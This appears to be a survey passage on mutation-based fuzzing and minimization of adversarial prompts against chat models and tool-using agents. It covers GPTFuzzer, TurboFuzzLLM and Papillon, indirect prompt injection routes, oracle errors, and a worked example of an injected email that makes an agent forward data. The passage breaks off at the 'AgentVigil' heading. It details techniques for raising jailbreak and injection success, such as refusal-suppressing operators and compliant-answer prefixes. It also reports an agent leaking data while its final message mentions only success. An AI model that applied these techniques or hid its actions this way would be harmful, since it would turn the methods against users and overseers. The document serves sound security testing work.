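# Mutating and minimizing adversarial prompts against language-model agents

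## Agents, attacks, and the software testing methods behind this work

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools such as a mail client or a database and reading what they return. Text from strangers can divert an agent from its user's task, so testers try to find such text before attackers do. One family of methods uses mutation and minimization. In mutation, the tester alters a known attack in many ways and keeps the variants that work better. In minimization, the tester deletes parts of a working variant until removing anything more would make the attack fail. Both come from techniques that software engineers developed earlier to test compilers, browsers and command-line utilities.

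### How an agent runs

An agent's run starts with a task from the user, such as summarizing the morning's mail. The model receives the task and a list of tools it may use, then produces a tool call, which names a tool and gives the arguments to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from at its next step. Each call can therefore depend on anything the tools returned earlier in the run. The model then issues another call or, if it treats the task as complete, writes a final answer. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) write this cycle as a short algorithm in *Indirect Prompt Injections*.

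Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call the log of an agent's run a trajectory. It records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the resulting observations. Trajectories often exceed 40 steps for an agent that resolves issues in a software project, and a misreading in the first step can affect every later step. Many failures show up only in the trajectory. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, ran 43 planted attacks against an undefended frontier model, and one worked. The agent sent the data out, but its final message mentioned only that the user's task had succeeded.

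An agent can also make different tool calls from one run to the next, even with the same task and the same mail, because the model samples its output. A single run is therefore weaker evidence of its behavior than it would be for a conventional program.

### Where an attacker's text gets in

The context is the weak point because the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the body of a retrieved email all reach the model as one stream of text, and nothing in the architecture marks which parts are instructions and which are data. Shaw gives the example of a user who asks an agent to open a vendor checklist and confirm that each vendor exists in a database. The checklist contains a comment, invisible to a human reader, with instructions to retrieve the vendors' bank details and send them to an outside address. If the agent follows the comment, it leaks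 the details to an attacker who never had access to the model, while the user sees a finished checklist.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to divert an agent from the user's task by planting instructions in material the agent reads. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues and Liu and colleagues with introducing and systematizing the idea. According to the survey, the attacker only needs to be able to place content somewhere the agent will look. The benchmark *LivePI* (2026) lists places where instructions can be planted: email messages, group chats, local files, web pages, code repositories, executables and the responses of online services. *ClawGuard* (2026) adds skill files, which are packaged instructions that users fetch from public repositories, and servers that offer tools through the Model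 Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software.

Results from mutating attacks at one entry point, such as email bodies, do not necessarily transfer to another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports that agents' robustness differed depending on whether byte-identical text appeared in a tool's output or in a tool's description.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that once planted text is in the context, it can change which tool the model selects, which arguments it supplies and how it interprets earlier results. A changed argument is the easiest of these to overlook because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted.

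### Jailbreaks are a different problem

A jailbreak is a prompt, usually typed by the user, that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user's request is legitimate and the adversary works through outside content. Bhagwatkar and colleagues and Shaw both assume this in their threat models. *AgentSys* (2026) argues that the indirect form can do more harm than an attack by the user, because an innocent user triggers it just by asking for the poisoned document, the agent's tools reach files and code, and one attacker can seed many pages at once.

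The two attacks also differ in what counts as a failure. A successful jailbreak yields content that the model should not have produced for anyone, whereas a successful injection may yield an action that is harmless in itself. For example, forwarding an email is a normal task for a mail agent and is a failure only if the user did not ask for it. Testing for jailbreaks therefore requires grading text, while testing for injections requires comparing the agent's actions with the user's task. The categories can overlap, since an attacker can put jailbreak wording inside a planted email, and a user can type adversarial instructions straight into the conversation, which *The Claws in Plain Sight* classes as direct prompt injection.

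### Fuzzing and test-case reduction

Fuzzing is automated testing that runs many altered inputs and keeps the informative ones. Early fuzzing used random inputs instead of altered ones. Barton Miller and his team sent long strings of random characters to UNIX utilities, and in the worst case 40 percent of the basic programs crashed or went into an endless loop, as Zeller recounts in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. Later fuzzers start with an input called a seed and make new variants of it by applying mutation operators. A mutation operator is a rule that turns one input into another, for instance by swapping two parts. For prompts, it can also be an instruction to a second language model to rephrase a passage.

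Fuzzing may produce a failing input with thousands of characters, most of them irrelevant to the failure. Test-case reduction strips out the irrelevant ones. The standard algorithm is delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt published in 2002. It removes blocks of the input, large ones first, keeping each removal only if the input still fails.

In July 1999, the Mozilla browser's bug database listed more than 370 reports that nobody had simplified, and the project appealed for volunteers to help. Zeller uses this backlog to explain the benefits of a minimal test case. It shortens the description of the problem and gives insight into the failure, because every remaining part is significant in reproducing it. It also merges duplicates, since one minimal case covers all current and future reports that differ from it only in irrelevant detail. In the Mozilla case study, Zeller's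 minimization method reduced 896 lines of HTML to one line and 95 user actions to three, in 139 automated test runs. The method also works on fuzzer output. For one graphics utility, it took 24 tests to reduce a million random characters to the one that caused the crash.

These reasons apply fairly well to agents. Two sentences that make an agent leak data are easier to discuss than a four-page email that does the same. Merging duplicates may be even more useful for agents, because a search that returns two hundred successful variants may have found anywhere from one weakness to two hundred. But merging is harder in natural language than it was for HTML, because two minimal prompts can exploit the same weakness without having a word in common.

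The Fuzzing Book's *Reducing Failure-Inducing Inputs*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends delta debugging provided that the test is deterministic and runs quickly. But an agent's behaviour varies between runs, and each test requires a full run with many model calls.

### The oracle, and how it goes wrong

Fuzzing and reduction both need an automatic check, called the oracle, to determine after every run whether the agent failed. An input on which the agent misbehaves is called a failing input, so a failure means the attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the oracle counts as failures.

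For a crashing program, the oracle needs almost no work because the operating system reports the crash. Agents have no such signal. Huo and colleagues note that the same query can lead to different, equally acceptable responses, so a tester cannot simply compare the output with one expected string. Most work uses one of two substitutes.

One way to tell whether an attack succeeded is to check the recorded tool calls or the state they leave behind. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, works this way. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo embeds attack text at marked points in realistic emails and files, then uses fixed functions to inspect the simulated environment and see whether an email was sent or money was moved. This check doesn't need a model to interpret the results, and it always gives the same verdict for the same record.

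A loose rule for judging whether an attack succeeded can misclassify many runs. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs twice. A rule that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's target tool gave a success rate of 21.7 percent (56 runs), while a rule that also examined the tool call's arguments gave 1.2 percent (three runs). In the other 53 runs, the agent had used a tool that the user's own task required. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a related fault in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which counts any call of a listed attack tool as a success even when the tool does something harmless. Their filter for tool outputs reduced the success rate to zero on AgentDojo but only to about 16 percent on Agent Security Bench, and they attribute the remainder to this rule.

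A strict rule instead misses attacks that the agent attempts but doesn't complete. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gives the case of an agent that attempts the attacker's bank transfer but sends it to the wrong account; AgentDojo's check counts the attack as failed. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes an attack meant to make the agent forward all unread mail, which counts as a success only if an exact copy of every message arrives, so a typo in the address is enough for the agent to pass. That is the wrong result for someone who wants to repair the agent, because the agent did follow the planted instruction. It makes sense to record attempts and completed attacks separately.

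Even a perfect scoring rule gives misleading results if the attack never reached the agent. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, a text-field mismatch silently dropped 39 of 43 payloads, yet each of those runs counted as an attack trial. For one small open model, the reported success rate of 62.8 percent fell to zero once the payloads arrived and the scoring examined arguments. Shaw worked alone and audited only one benchmark with fixed attacks, so the size of these errors elsewhere is unknown. The scoring comparison is hard to dispute, however, because both rules were applied to the same records.

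The other substitute is a judge model, a second language model that reads the agent's output and labels it. Testers need one when the failure lies in the text, as it does in most jailbreaks. Judges differ in what they count as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on the same human-labelled responses. JailbreakRadar's criteria accept incomplete or fictionalized content, whereas StrongReject scores an answer by how specific and convincing it is. On 330 responses with the outright refusals removed, JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5 percent of the time, but its precision was 64.7 percent, so more than a third of the successes it reported were failures according to the human labels. The best of the six, JADES, wrongly flagged as successful 3.9 percent of the unsuccessful responses in that set and 5.8 percent in another, although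 the second set came from the work that introduced JADES.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels for responses to automated attacks and found that four safety judges performed little better than chance. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out plain refusals, which any judge gets right. The result is therefore about doubtful cases, but these are the cases an automated search turns up.

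Judges miss real failures too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its three-evaluator setup agreed with human labels on 89.0 percent of 600 examples, with few false alarms, but missed 33 percent of the true jailbreaks in biology and 11.4 percent of those in cybersecurity. The most encouraging result comes from an agent study, *SynChain* (2026), in which a judge with access to execution logs agreed with blinded human reviewers on 96 of 100 runs. All four errors were false alarms. A log of actions may be easier to judge than possibly harmful prose, but 100 runs from one study are weak evidence for that.

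A search amplifies its oracle's errors. If an oracle wrongly flags a fraction *q* of harmless runs, and its errors are independent, a search that tries *N* variants, none of which works, has a 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N* chance of at least one false success. With *q* at 5.8 percent, JADES's rate on the second set, and fifty variants, that chance is 95 percent. A search that generates new variants from its apparent successes then moves toward whatever fooled the oracle. *A Coin Flip for Safety* documents this amplification for Best-of-N, an attack that samples up to 10,000 randomly perturbed versions of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks when scored by the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. When an oracle instead misses a real success, the search discards a good seed.

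Minimization depends on the oracle in the same way, because it deletes anything whose removal leaves the oracle's verdict at "fail". When Zeller minimized fuzzed inputs to UNIX utilities with an oracle that accepted any crash, those for the document formatter NROFF often shrank to two or three characters. When the oracle also required the crash to occur at the same place in the program as the original, more than fifty characters usually remained. The tiny inputs had triggered a different bug. This problem, called slippage, occurs when a reduction ends on an input that fails for a different reason from the original. It does not always happen (the stricter oracle changed nothing for three of the six utilities), and the short result doesn't show whether it has. An oracle that misses failures makes the minimizer keep fragments it could have deleted.

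### A running example

In this example, an agent summarizes emails from suppliers and can forward messages. The user asks only for a summary. One of the emails contains eight planted fragments, F1 to F8, in addition to its ordinary text. A fragment is a unit that minimization may delete, such as a sentence. The method doesn't depend on the fragments' content. The agent wrongly forwards a message only when F3 and F6 are both present, and for simplicity, it does so on every such run.

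Eight fragments allow 256 combinations, counting the empty one. The agent fails on the 64 that contain both F3 and F6. A tester who tests the fragments one at a time sees eight harmless runs and may conclude that the email is safe. Starting with the full email and deleting fragments can reduce it to just F3 and F6, and removing either one then stops the failure.

The oracle for this task counts any executed call of the forwarding tool as a failure, since the user asked for no forwarding. If the user had also asked the agent to forward invoices to the accounts department, the same rule would count every correct run as a failure, even on an email with none of the eight fragments. Minimization would then delete all eight and return an empty attack. To avoid this, the oracle would have to compare the recipient and the message with what the user requested. Zeller's algorithm requires that the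 full input fail and the empty one pass, so a quick run of the agent on the clean email beforehand would expose the mistake.

The tester picks a seed, here an email with a known injection, and mutates it into a batch of variants. The agent runs on each variant in a sandbox that logs its tool calls, and the oracle evaluates the log. The tester keeps the variants that made the agent fail, or come closer to failing, and uses them as seeds for the next round. Once a variant reliably makes the agent fail, the tester minimizes it, which in the example leaves F3 and F6. To diagnose the failure, the tester uses these two fragments and the trajectory to form a hypothesis about why the fragments together lead to the forwarding call, then checks it with further runs. After a repair to the agent or its tools, the tester reruns the minimal input, along with new variants of it and ordinary supplier emails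 that the agent should still summarize correctly.

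## How prompts are mutated and selected

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) brought mutation-based fuzzing to language models by adapting AFL, a fuzzer for conventional software. AFL keeps a mutated input if it makes the program follow a code path that no earlier input reached. A tester with access only to a model's public interface can't see such paths, so GPTFuzzer keeps a mutated prompt if the model's answer counts as a jailbreak. Later systems have changed almost every component, but most still repeat the same loop of mutating prompts, testing them, and choosing which to keep.

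### The loop

GPTFuzzer mutates templates. A template is a scenario or a set of instructions with a placeholder, which the fuzzer fills with a question that the model should refuse. The question stays the same however much the template changes.

1. **Seed pool.** The pool starts with 77 templates that people had written and shared online. Yu and colleagues left out templates that fit only one question and rewrote multi-turn ones as a single message.
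2. **Seed selection.** The fuzzer picks one template from the pool.
3. **Mutation.** A second language model, ChatGPT in these experiments, turns the template into a new one by following the instruction for one of five operators.
4. **Execution.** The fuzzer puts the question into the placeholder and sends the result to the target model.
5. **Judgement.** A classifier labels the target's response as a jailbreak or a refusal.
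6. **Pool update.** A successful template joins the pool, where later rounds can mutate it again. The fuzzer discards an unsuccessful one. Either way, it updates the record of the seed that produced the variant.

The loop repeats until the query budget runs out or the fuzzer meets another stopping condition, such as a first success on the question.

To build the judge, Yu and colleagues collected 7,700 ChatGPT responses (77 templates times 100 questions), labelled them by hand and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 80 percent of them. They counted a response as a jailbreak if it gave the prohibited content, even with warnings attached. On the other 1,540 responses, the judge was right 96.2 percent of the time, compared with 92.0 percent for GPT-4, and took 37 seconds, compared with 87 minutes. These responses answered questions that were not in the training data, but they came from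 the same 77 templates and from ChatGPT, so the judge may do worse on unfamiliar templates or on another model's answers.

When GPTFuzzer attacks 100 questions at once, a template's score is the share of questions it jailbreaks, and any template that scores above zero enters the seed pool. Even a template that works on only one question becomes a seed, so the selection rule has to distinguish strong seeds from weak ones.

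### Mutation operators

GPTFuzzer's five operators differ in how much of the seed they leave alone. All of them keep the placeholder.

| Operator | What it changes | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | The wording, tense and order of the sentences | The meaning |
| Shorten | Sentences that the mutator model finds too long | The overall meaning and the remaining sentences |
| Expand | Adds three new sentences at the start | The entire original text |
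| Crossover | Merges two templates into one | Some material from each |
| Generate | The story or scenario | The style |

In the supplier email with planted fragments F1 to F8, the agent wrongly forwards a message only if F3 and F6 are both present. Expanding the email adds three new sentences before F1, and the agent still fails. Shortening it might merge F3 into F2 and drop the part of F3 that the attack needed, making the email harmless. Crossover with a second planted email, made of fragments G1 to G6, might produce F1, F3, G2, F6 and G5, which still works because it contains both F3 and F6. Generating a similar email may keep neither fragment, in which case the attack works only if the new text happens to have the same effect.

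AFL's own operators make random edits to binary or structured data. Yu and colleagues rejected them because random edits to prose tend to produce broken grammar or nonsense, which is unlikely to work on a model. A language model writes coherent variants, and because it samples its output, applying the same operator twice to the same seed gives two different templates. Fluent text also helps an attacker get past some defences, which block text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. Best-of-N still uses random edits and makes up for their low success rate by trying many variants.

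The choice of operators partly reflects what mutator models could do in 2023. Yu and colleagues wanted an operator that inserted new material inside a template, and they graded several models' attempts by hand from 0 to 3. ChatGPT averaged 0.23 and GPT-4 averaged 1.96, but GPT-4 took almost three times as long, so they used ChatGPT and settled for an operator that added text at the front. A tester with a current mutator model has no reason to limit that operator to the front of the template.

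Yu and colleagues tested the fuzzer against Llama-2-7B-Chat with all five operators together and with each one alone. The best single template found with all five jailbroke the model on 60 percent of the questions, compared with 47 percent for crossover alone, 39 for expand, 37 for generate, 32 for rephrase and 23 for shorten. The best human-written template had already reached 20 percent, so shortening alone barely improved on it. The results include no spread across repeated runs, and the ranking of expand, generate and rephrase could easily change.

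A language model can also change a prompt too much. The risk is greater when a tester mutates the whole prompt, because no placeholder protects the request. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fuzzer, LEST, that starts from 97 complete prompts and checks each variant for changed intent, unnatural wording and near-duplication. It rejects a variant whose perplexity is more than twice that of the original seed. Without the intent check, a search can count a success when the mutation has only turned a request the model should refuse into one it may answer.

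### Choosing the next seed

Picking seeds at random, as LEST still does, is simple, but it uses as many queries on the weakest templates as on the strongest, and templates vary greatly in strength. Always picking the best seed so far would concentrate the search on any seed that did well early by chance.

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, handles this by giving each seed a score and choosing the highest:

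score = *r̄* + *c* × √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r̄* is the average reward of the seed's variants so far, *n* is how often the fuzzer has selected the seed, *N* is the total number of rounds, and *c* is a constant that the tester sets. When the fuzzer tests a single question, the reward is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the fuzzer selects the seed and grows slowly while the fuzzer selects other seeds.

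Suppose that after 30 rounds the pool holds three seeds with these invented records:

| Seed | Times selected | Successes | Average reward | Score if *c* = 1 | Score if *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.42 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 0.30 |

With *c* at 1, the fuzzer selects C, even though C has failed both times it was tried. Two failures are weak evidence, and C's bonus of 1.51 outweighs A's record. If C fails on three more queries, its score falls to 1.31, then 1.18, then 1.08, at which point B overtakes it. With *c* at 0.2, the bonuses are too small to change the selection, and the fuzzer stays with A. The selection switches from A to C at a *c* of about 0.43.

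Yu and colleagues found that UCB still concentrated on a few families. Once a seed succeeds, its variants join the pool and tend to succeed too, so the search ends up exploring descendants of one template. To fix this, they used MCTS-Explore, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly walks down a tree of options and updates its estimates from the results. The original seeds are children of the root, and each successful variant is a child of the template it came from.

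To choose a seed, the fuzzer starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score, given by the UCB formula with *N* replaced by the number of visits to the current node. MCTS-Explore stops after each step with probability *p*, so a template that already has descendants can be the seed again. Ordinary tree search would always continue to a leaf and never reuse such a template.

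The other change is to the reward. After a success, the fuzzer computes

reward = max(reward − *α* × path length, *β*)

and averages the result into every node on the path. A failure adds a zero to the same averages. With *α* at 0.1 and *β* at 0.2 (invented values), a full success from an original seed, whose path is the root and the seed, earns 0.8. A success two generations further down earns 0.6. Long lineages therefore earn less for each success, and *β* keeps the reward from reaching zero or going negative.

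In the Llama-2 test, the best template found with random selection worked on 37 percent of questions, compared with 29 percent when seeds were taken in turn, 55 percent with UCB and 60 percent with MCTS-Explore. Most of the gain came from using past results to choose seeds, which both UCB and MCTS-Explore do. The extra five points from MCTS-Explore's tree are less certain because there is only one figure per method. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, describes the same fuzzer under its later name, LLM-Fuzzer, with a UCB rule and no tree.

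### What the seeds contribute

Llama-2-7B-Chat was the most resistant of the three models that Yu and colleagues started with. The human-written templates failed on 46 of the 100 questions. GPTFuzzer was then allowed up to 500 queries for each of these, and its success depended heavily on which templates it started from. It jailbroke the model on all 46 questions when seeded with the five best human templates, using an average of 22 queries. It succeeded on 43 when seeded with all 77 templates, averaging 178 queries, and on 21 when seeded only with templates that had never worked on this model, averaging 359.

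The figure of 22 excludes the 7,700 queries that Yu and colleagues had already made to the same target, running all 77 templates on all 100 questions to find the five best. The result for the failed templates is more interesting to a tester, because it means a template's failure doesn't show that the model is safe from variants of that template.

### TurboFuzzLLM

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, tried to use GPTFuzzer at Amazon Web Services and ran into three problems. The mutation operators produced too narrow a range of templates. The templates kept jailbreaking the same questions and failing on the harder ones. The fuzzer also tried every new template on every question, even when the template was clearly ineffective.

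They added five operators. Two insert fixed text, either rules that make the usual wording of a refusal harder to produce or the opening words of a compliant answer. A third adds new material at the end of a template. The other two use earlier successes. The "transfer" operator picks at random from the ten most successful variants found so far in the whole search. It shows the mutator model that variant and its original template, then asks the model to work out the change and apply it to a different template. If four mutations produced the variant, the new template gets the equivalent of all four in one step. The "few shots" operator instead shows the mutator three of the best variants from the template's own family.

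TurboFuzzLLM also learns which operator suits which family. It keeps a table with a row for each original template and a column for each operator, and updates an entry after every use by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (*r* + *γ* × highest value in the row)

The reward *r* is the new template's success rate, *α* sets how fast the table changes (0.4 in the experiments) and *γ* sets how much of the highest value in the row is added to the reward (0.1). If an entry stands at 0.20, the highest in its row is 0.30 and the new template jailbreaks half the questions, the entry becomes 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × (0.50 + 0.03), or about 0.33. At first, the fuzzer picks operators uniformly at random in every round. Later, it does so in one round in five and otherwise uses the table's values as weights. It selects templates with a similar table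 that has no rows for families.

The efficiency measures are simpler. The fuzzer drops a question once it has been jailbroken, tries the original templates before mutating any, and abandons a template after it fails on 10 percent of the questions, with a minimum of four failures and a maximum of 20. With 200 questions, this last rule saves up to 180 queries on a useless template. It also discards some useful templates. If a template works on ten of the 200 questions, a random first 20 will miss all ten about a third of the time. TurboFuzzLLM therefore includes an operator that leaves a template unchanged, so that a later round can try an abandoned template on the questions it missed.

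Goel and colleagues gave each fuzzer 4,000 queries for 200 harmful questions, or 20 per question. On GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM jailbroke 98 percent of the questions and GPTFuzzer 28 percent. They also report that TurboFuzzLLM used 20 queries per jailbreak and GPTFuzzer 73, but this is nearly the same result, because they divided all queries by the number of questions jailbroken and both fuzzers used about all of their queries. The small query budget particularly limited GPTFuzzer, since trying one template on 200 questions takes 200 queries and 4,000 queries cover only 20 to 30 templates. With five times as many queries, GPTFuzzer reached 69 percent.

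The ablation on GPT-4o fits this reading. Without the rule for abandoning templates, TurboFuzzLLM's success rate fell from 98 to 31 percent. Without the new operators it fell to 54 percent, and most of that drop came from removing the transfer operator and the one that constrains refusals. Removing both new selection rules left it at 76 percent. Replacing only the template-selection rule with MCTS-Explore gave 72 percent, and removing only the operator-selection rule gave 75. Removing both rules should not do less harm than removing one, so differences of a few points probably mean little. Anyone building such a fuzzer would do well to make it stop hopeless trials early before trying to improve its selection rules.

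### Papillon

*Papillon* (2024) starts with an empty pool of templates, on the reasoning that a system that depends on known templates becomes less effective once developers have trained their models against them. In the first stage, the fuzzer makes up to ten attempts at each question. A mutator model writes a template for that question by giving the target a role to play or setting the question in a fictional scene. Templates that work go into the pool. In the second stage, the fuzzer takes the questions that are still unsolved, selects seeds from the pool with MCTS-Explore and adds an operator that writes three introductory sentences about the current question.

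*Papillon* starts with an empty pool but still relies on human knowledge. It puts role-playing and fictional scenes, already familiar from human-written jailbreaks, in the operators' instructions instead of the seeds. The paper describes this reliance as minimal. Against GPT-4, role-play alone succeeded on 34 percent of questions, both first-stage operators together on 46 percent, and all three operators on 80 percent.

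The table gives success rates from the two comparisons with GPTFuzzer. *Papillon* allowed 100 queries per question and used a different question set and judge, so its rows are not comparable with those of Goel and colleagues.

| Comparison | Target model | GPTFuzzer | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-4o | 28% | 98% |
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 100% |
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
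| Goel and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 36% | 100% |
| *Papillon* | GPT-4 | 22% | 80% |
| *Papillon* | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88% | 90% |
| *Papillon* | Gemini-Pro | 10% | 82% |
| *Papillon* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38% | 58% |

The Gemini-Pro figure comes from the paper's results, but its abstract gives 74 percent. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the commercial models, neither newer system has much room to improve on GPTFuzzer.

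*Papillon* averages query counts only over the questions that a system jailbroke, which leaves out the queries used on failures. By that measure, GPTFuzzer needed fewer queries than Papillon on GPT-4, 19.6 against 27.2, but it failed on 78 percent of the questions. If each failure used the full 100 queries, GPTFuzzer used about 374 queries per jailbroken question and Papillon used about 52.

Developers have since replaced every model in the table, so none of these rates describes a current one. Robustness can also change within months. Yu and colleagues tested the human-written templates on the March and June 2023 releases of ChatGPT. An average of 51.6 of the 77 templates worked for each question on the March release, but only 22.4 did on the June release. The success rates of seven templates fell by more than 90 percentage points. Training a model on the attacks can have a similar effect.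 After Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on successful prompts paired with safe answers, TurboFuzzLLM's success rate against it fell from 100 to 26 percent. These papers are therefore mostly useful for comparing methods under the same conditions.

### Learning from failed variants

GPTFuzzer's loop scores every failed template for a single question as zero, whether the target nearly complied or refused at once. When almost everything fails, all the averages are zero and the selection rule can use only the bonus to choose between templates. A graded score gives the rule more information. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that scores each response between 0 and 1 with a moderation model, then multiplies the score by 0.85 if the response is a refusal. For an agent, the recorded tool calls can supply a graded score.

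In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) score each prompt before sending it. They train a small classifier on an open model's internal activity to estimate how likely a prompt is to be refused. Different models largely agreed on which prompts were risky, with rank correlations often near 0.90, so the open model can stand in for a closed one. The researchers also found that a few words account for most of the tendency to refuse. Their fuzzer, TriageFuzz, concentrates its edits on those words and favours variants with a lower estimated risk of refusal. They report success rates of 84 percent on GPT-4o and 94 percent on GPT-3.5 with only 25 queries, though both models were old by 2026. The method identifies words that lead to refusal, so a tester still has to separately find the words that make an attack work.

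Even with a graded score, one family of similar prompts can still take over the pool. *Incremental Speciation* sorts prompts by similarity into groups, or species, and uses these groups when choosing parents. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps an archive divided into cells and stores several prompts in each, so a strong prompt in one cell doesn't displace a weaker one of another kind.

Other systems mutate something other than the prompt's wording. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) represents an attack as a list of strategies, each switched on or off, and recombines the lists. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) mutate the chat template, the formatting that tells a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. They reward a variant both for jailbreaking the target model and for preserving the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks, because a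 jailbreak demonstrates little if it leaves the model incoherent. Adding a second term to the reward in this way can also control prompt length.

### Why prompts grow, and how to stop them

If the fuzzer selects prompts only for success, they tend to get longer. Suppose a mutation adds three irrelevant sentences to the supplier email. The email still contains F3 and F6, the agent still forwards it, and the longer version enters the pool with the same reward as the shorter one. Its descendants inherit the added sentences and may gain more. A mutation that removes text is riskier, because if it removes F3 or F6, the fuzzer discards the result.

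GPTFuzzer's instructions to its mutator also favor longer templates. The crossover instruction requires at least 100 words, and none of the five instructions sets a maximum. Crossover and expand each produced about a quarter of GPTFuzzer's templates, more than any of the other three operators. Yu and colleagues suggest that safety-trained models may be more vulnerable to longer templates, but they say this needs further investigation.

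*Papillon* states that longer prompts generally succeed more often, but its measurements support this only up to a point. On GPT-4, raising the length limit from 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) increased success from 36 to 78 percent. Limits of 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens gave 66, 80, 72 and 76 percent. On Gemini-Pro, the rate peaked at 82 percent with a 200-token limit and dropped to 52 percent with a 300-token limit. A very short prompt may have no room for a working scenario, but these figures give little reason to think that length itself helps beyond about 100 tokens. *Papillon* also reports that GPTFuzzer's prompts averaged 534 tokens in a test on GPT-4. Some of that length probably came from the human-written seeds, which were often long, so the average doesn't measure growth during the search.

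A fuzzer can limit prompt length while it searches. Papillon limits the mutator's output, by default to 200 tokens for a new template and 100 for an expansion. Another option is to penalize length in the reward. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) does this when searching for prompts that make a model produce excessively long answers. It adds one point for every token in the answer and subtracts two for every token in the prompt, so an added prompt token must lengthen the answer by more than two tokens to raise the score. For jailbreaks, a tester could subtract 0.001 per token from the success rate. A 500-token template that works 60 percent of the time would then score 0.10, and a 200-token template that works half the time would score 0.30. The tester has to judge how much reliability to give up for a shorter prompt, and if the penalty is too high, the search will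 discard its best seeds.

The most restrictive option is to allow only deletions. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) does this for prompts that teach a model a task by example. Each variant keeps some of the original tokens, and a mutation deletes more of them. The resulting prompts often read as nonsense but outperform carefully written ones. This search is close to minimization, but its goal is a better prompt, and it doesn't have to show that every remaining token is necessary.

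A length limit also doesn't ensure that every part of a prompt is needed. Papillon's mutator writes new text to fit the limit, and a 200-token template may still contain 150 tokens that have no effect. In the email example, a limit of four fragments might produce reworded versions of F3 and F6 plus two fragments of filler. Minimization only removes text and tests each removal on the agent, so it keeps text only when removing it stops the failure.

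This difference also explains why *Papillon* found that compressing finished jailbreak prompts often made them fail, whether by simple deletion and substitution or with LongLLMLingua, a dedicated compression method. LongLLMLingua decides what to drop by estimating how much each token matters to the output, and the paper describes no step that tests the attack after each cut and undoes cuts that break it. The result doesn't count against minimization, because a minimizer includes that step. Its final prompt therefore still reproduces the problem, provided that the agent behaves the same way each time. The tests require extra runs of the agent, but a length limit during the search reduces their number by leaving the minimizer less text to work through.

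## Mutating attacks on agents that use tools

The fuzzers described so far send a chat model a complete prompt and grade a single reply. In an indirect prompt injection against an agent, the tester controls only one email or web page among everything the agent reads, and the outcome depends on a series of tool calls. Four fuzzers from 2025 and 2026 adapt the basic loop to agents. They differ mainly in what they measure after each run.

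### Why methods for chat models carry over poorly

A jailbreak template can set up a whole scenario because the model has no other task. An agent that reads text planted in a supplier's email is already working on a summary, so an unrelated request stands out. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. When an outside tool returned a standard injection instead of its scan results, the agent treated the text as suspicious and ignored it.

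An agent that accepts the planted instruction still has to carry it out. In AgentDojo, an attack goal takes between one and twenty steps. If a goal needs four steps and the agent completes each with probability 0.8, it reaches the goal in only 41 percent of the runs where it accepts the instruction.

Runs are also expensive, since each one needs many model calls and a fresh copy of the mailbox or files. Zhang and colleagues allowed only 50 runs of Gemini CLI for each group of five attack goals because more would have cost too much.

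With so few runs, the fuzzer has to learn something from each one, but a check for final success usually shows only that the attack failed. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, call this signal extremely sparse and warn that it can reduce fuzzing to random search. The sparsity depends on the agent. AgentDojo pairs each user task with attack goals, and its handcrafted attacks worked on 38 percent of the pairs when the agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, but on only 12 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

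The supplier email shows how an intermediate signal can reduce the number of runs a fuzzer needs. Suppose the tester starts from a version with neither F3 nor F6, and each mutation has a 1 in 20 chance of adding F3 and an independent 1 in 20 chance of adding F6. A fuzzer that keeps only successful variants needs a single mutation to add both, which takes 400 runs on average. Now suppose that F3 alone makes the agent look up an outside contact without forwarding anything. A fuzzer that records the lookup and builds on that variant needs about 20 runs to add F3 and another 20 to add F6.

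### AgentVigil

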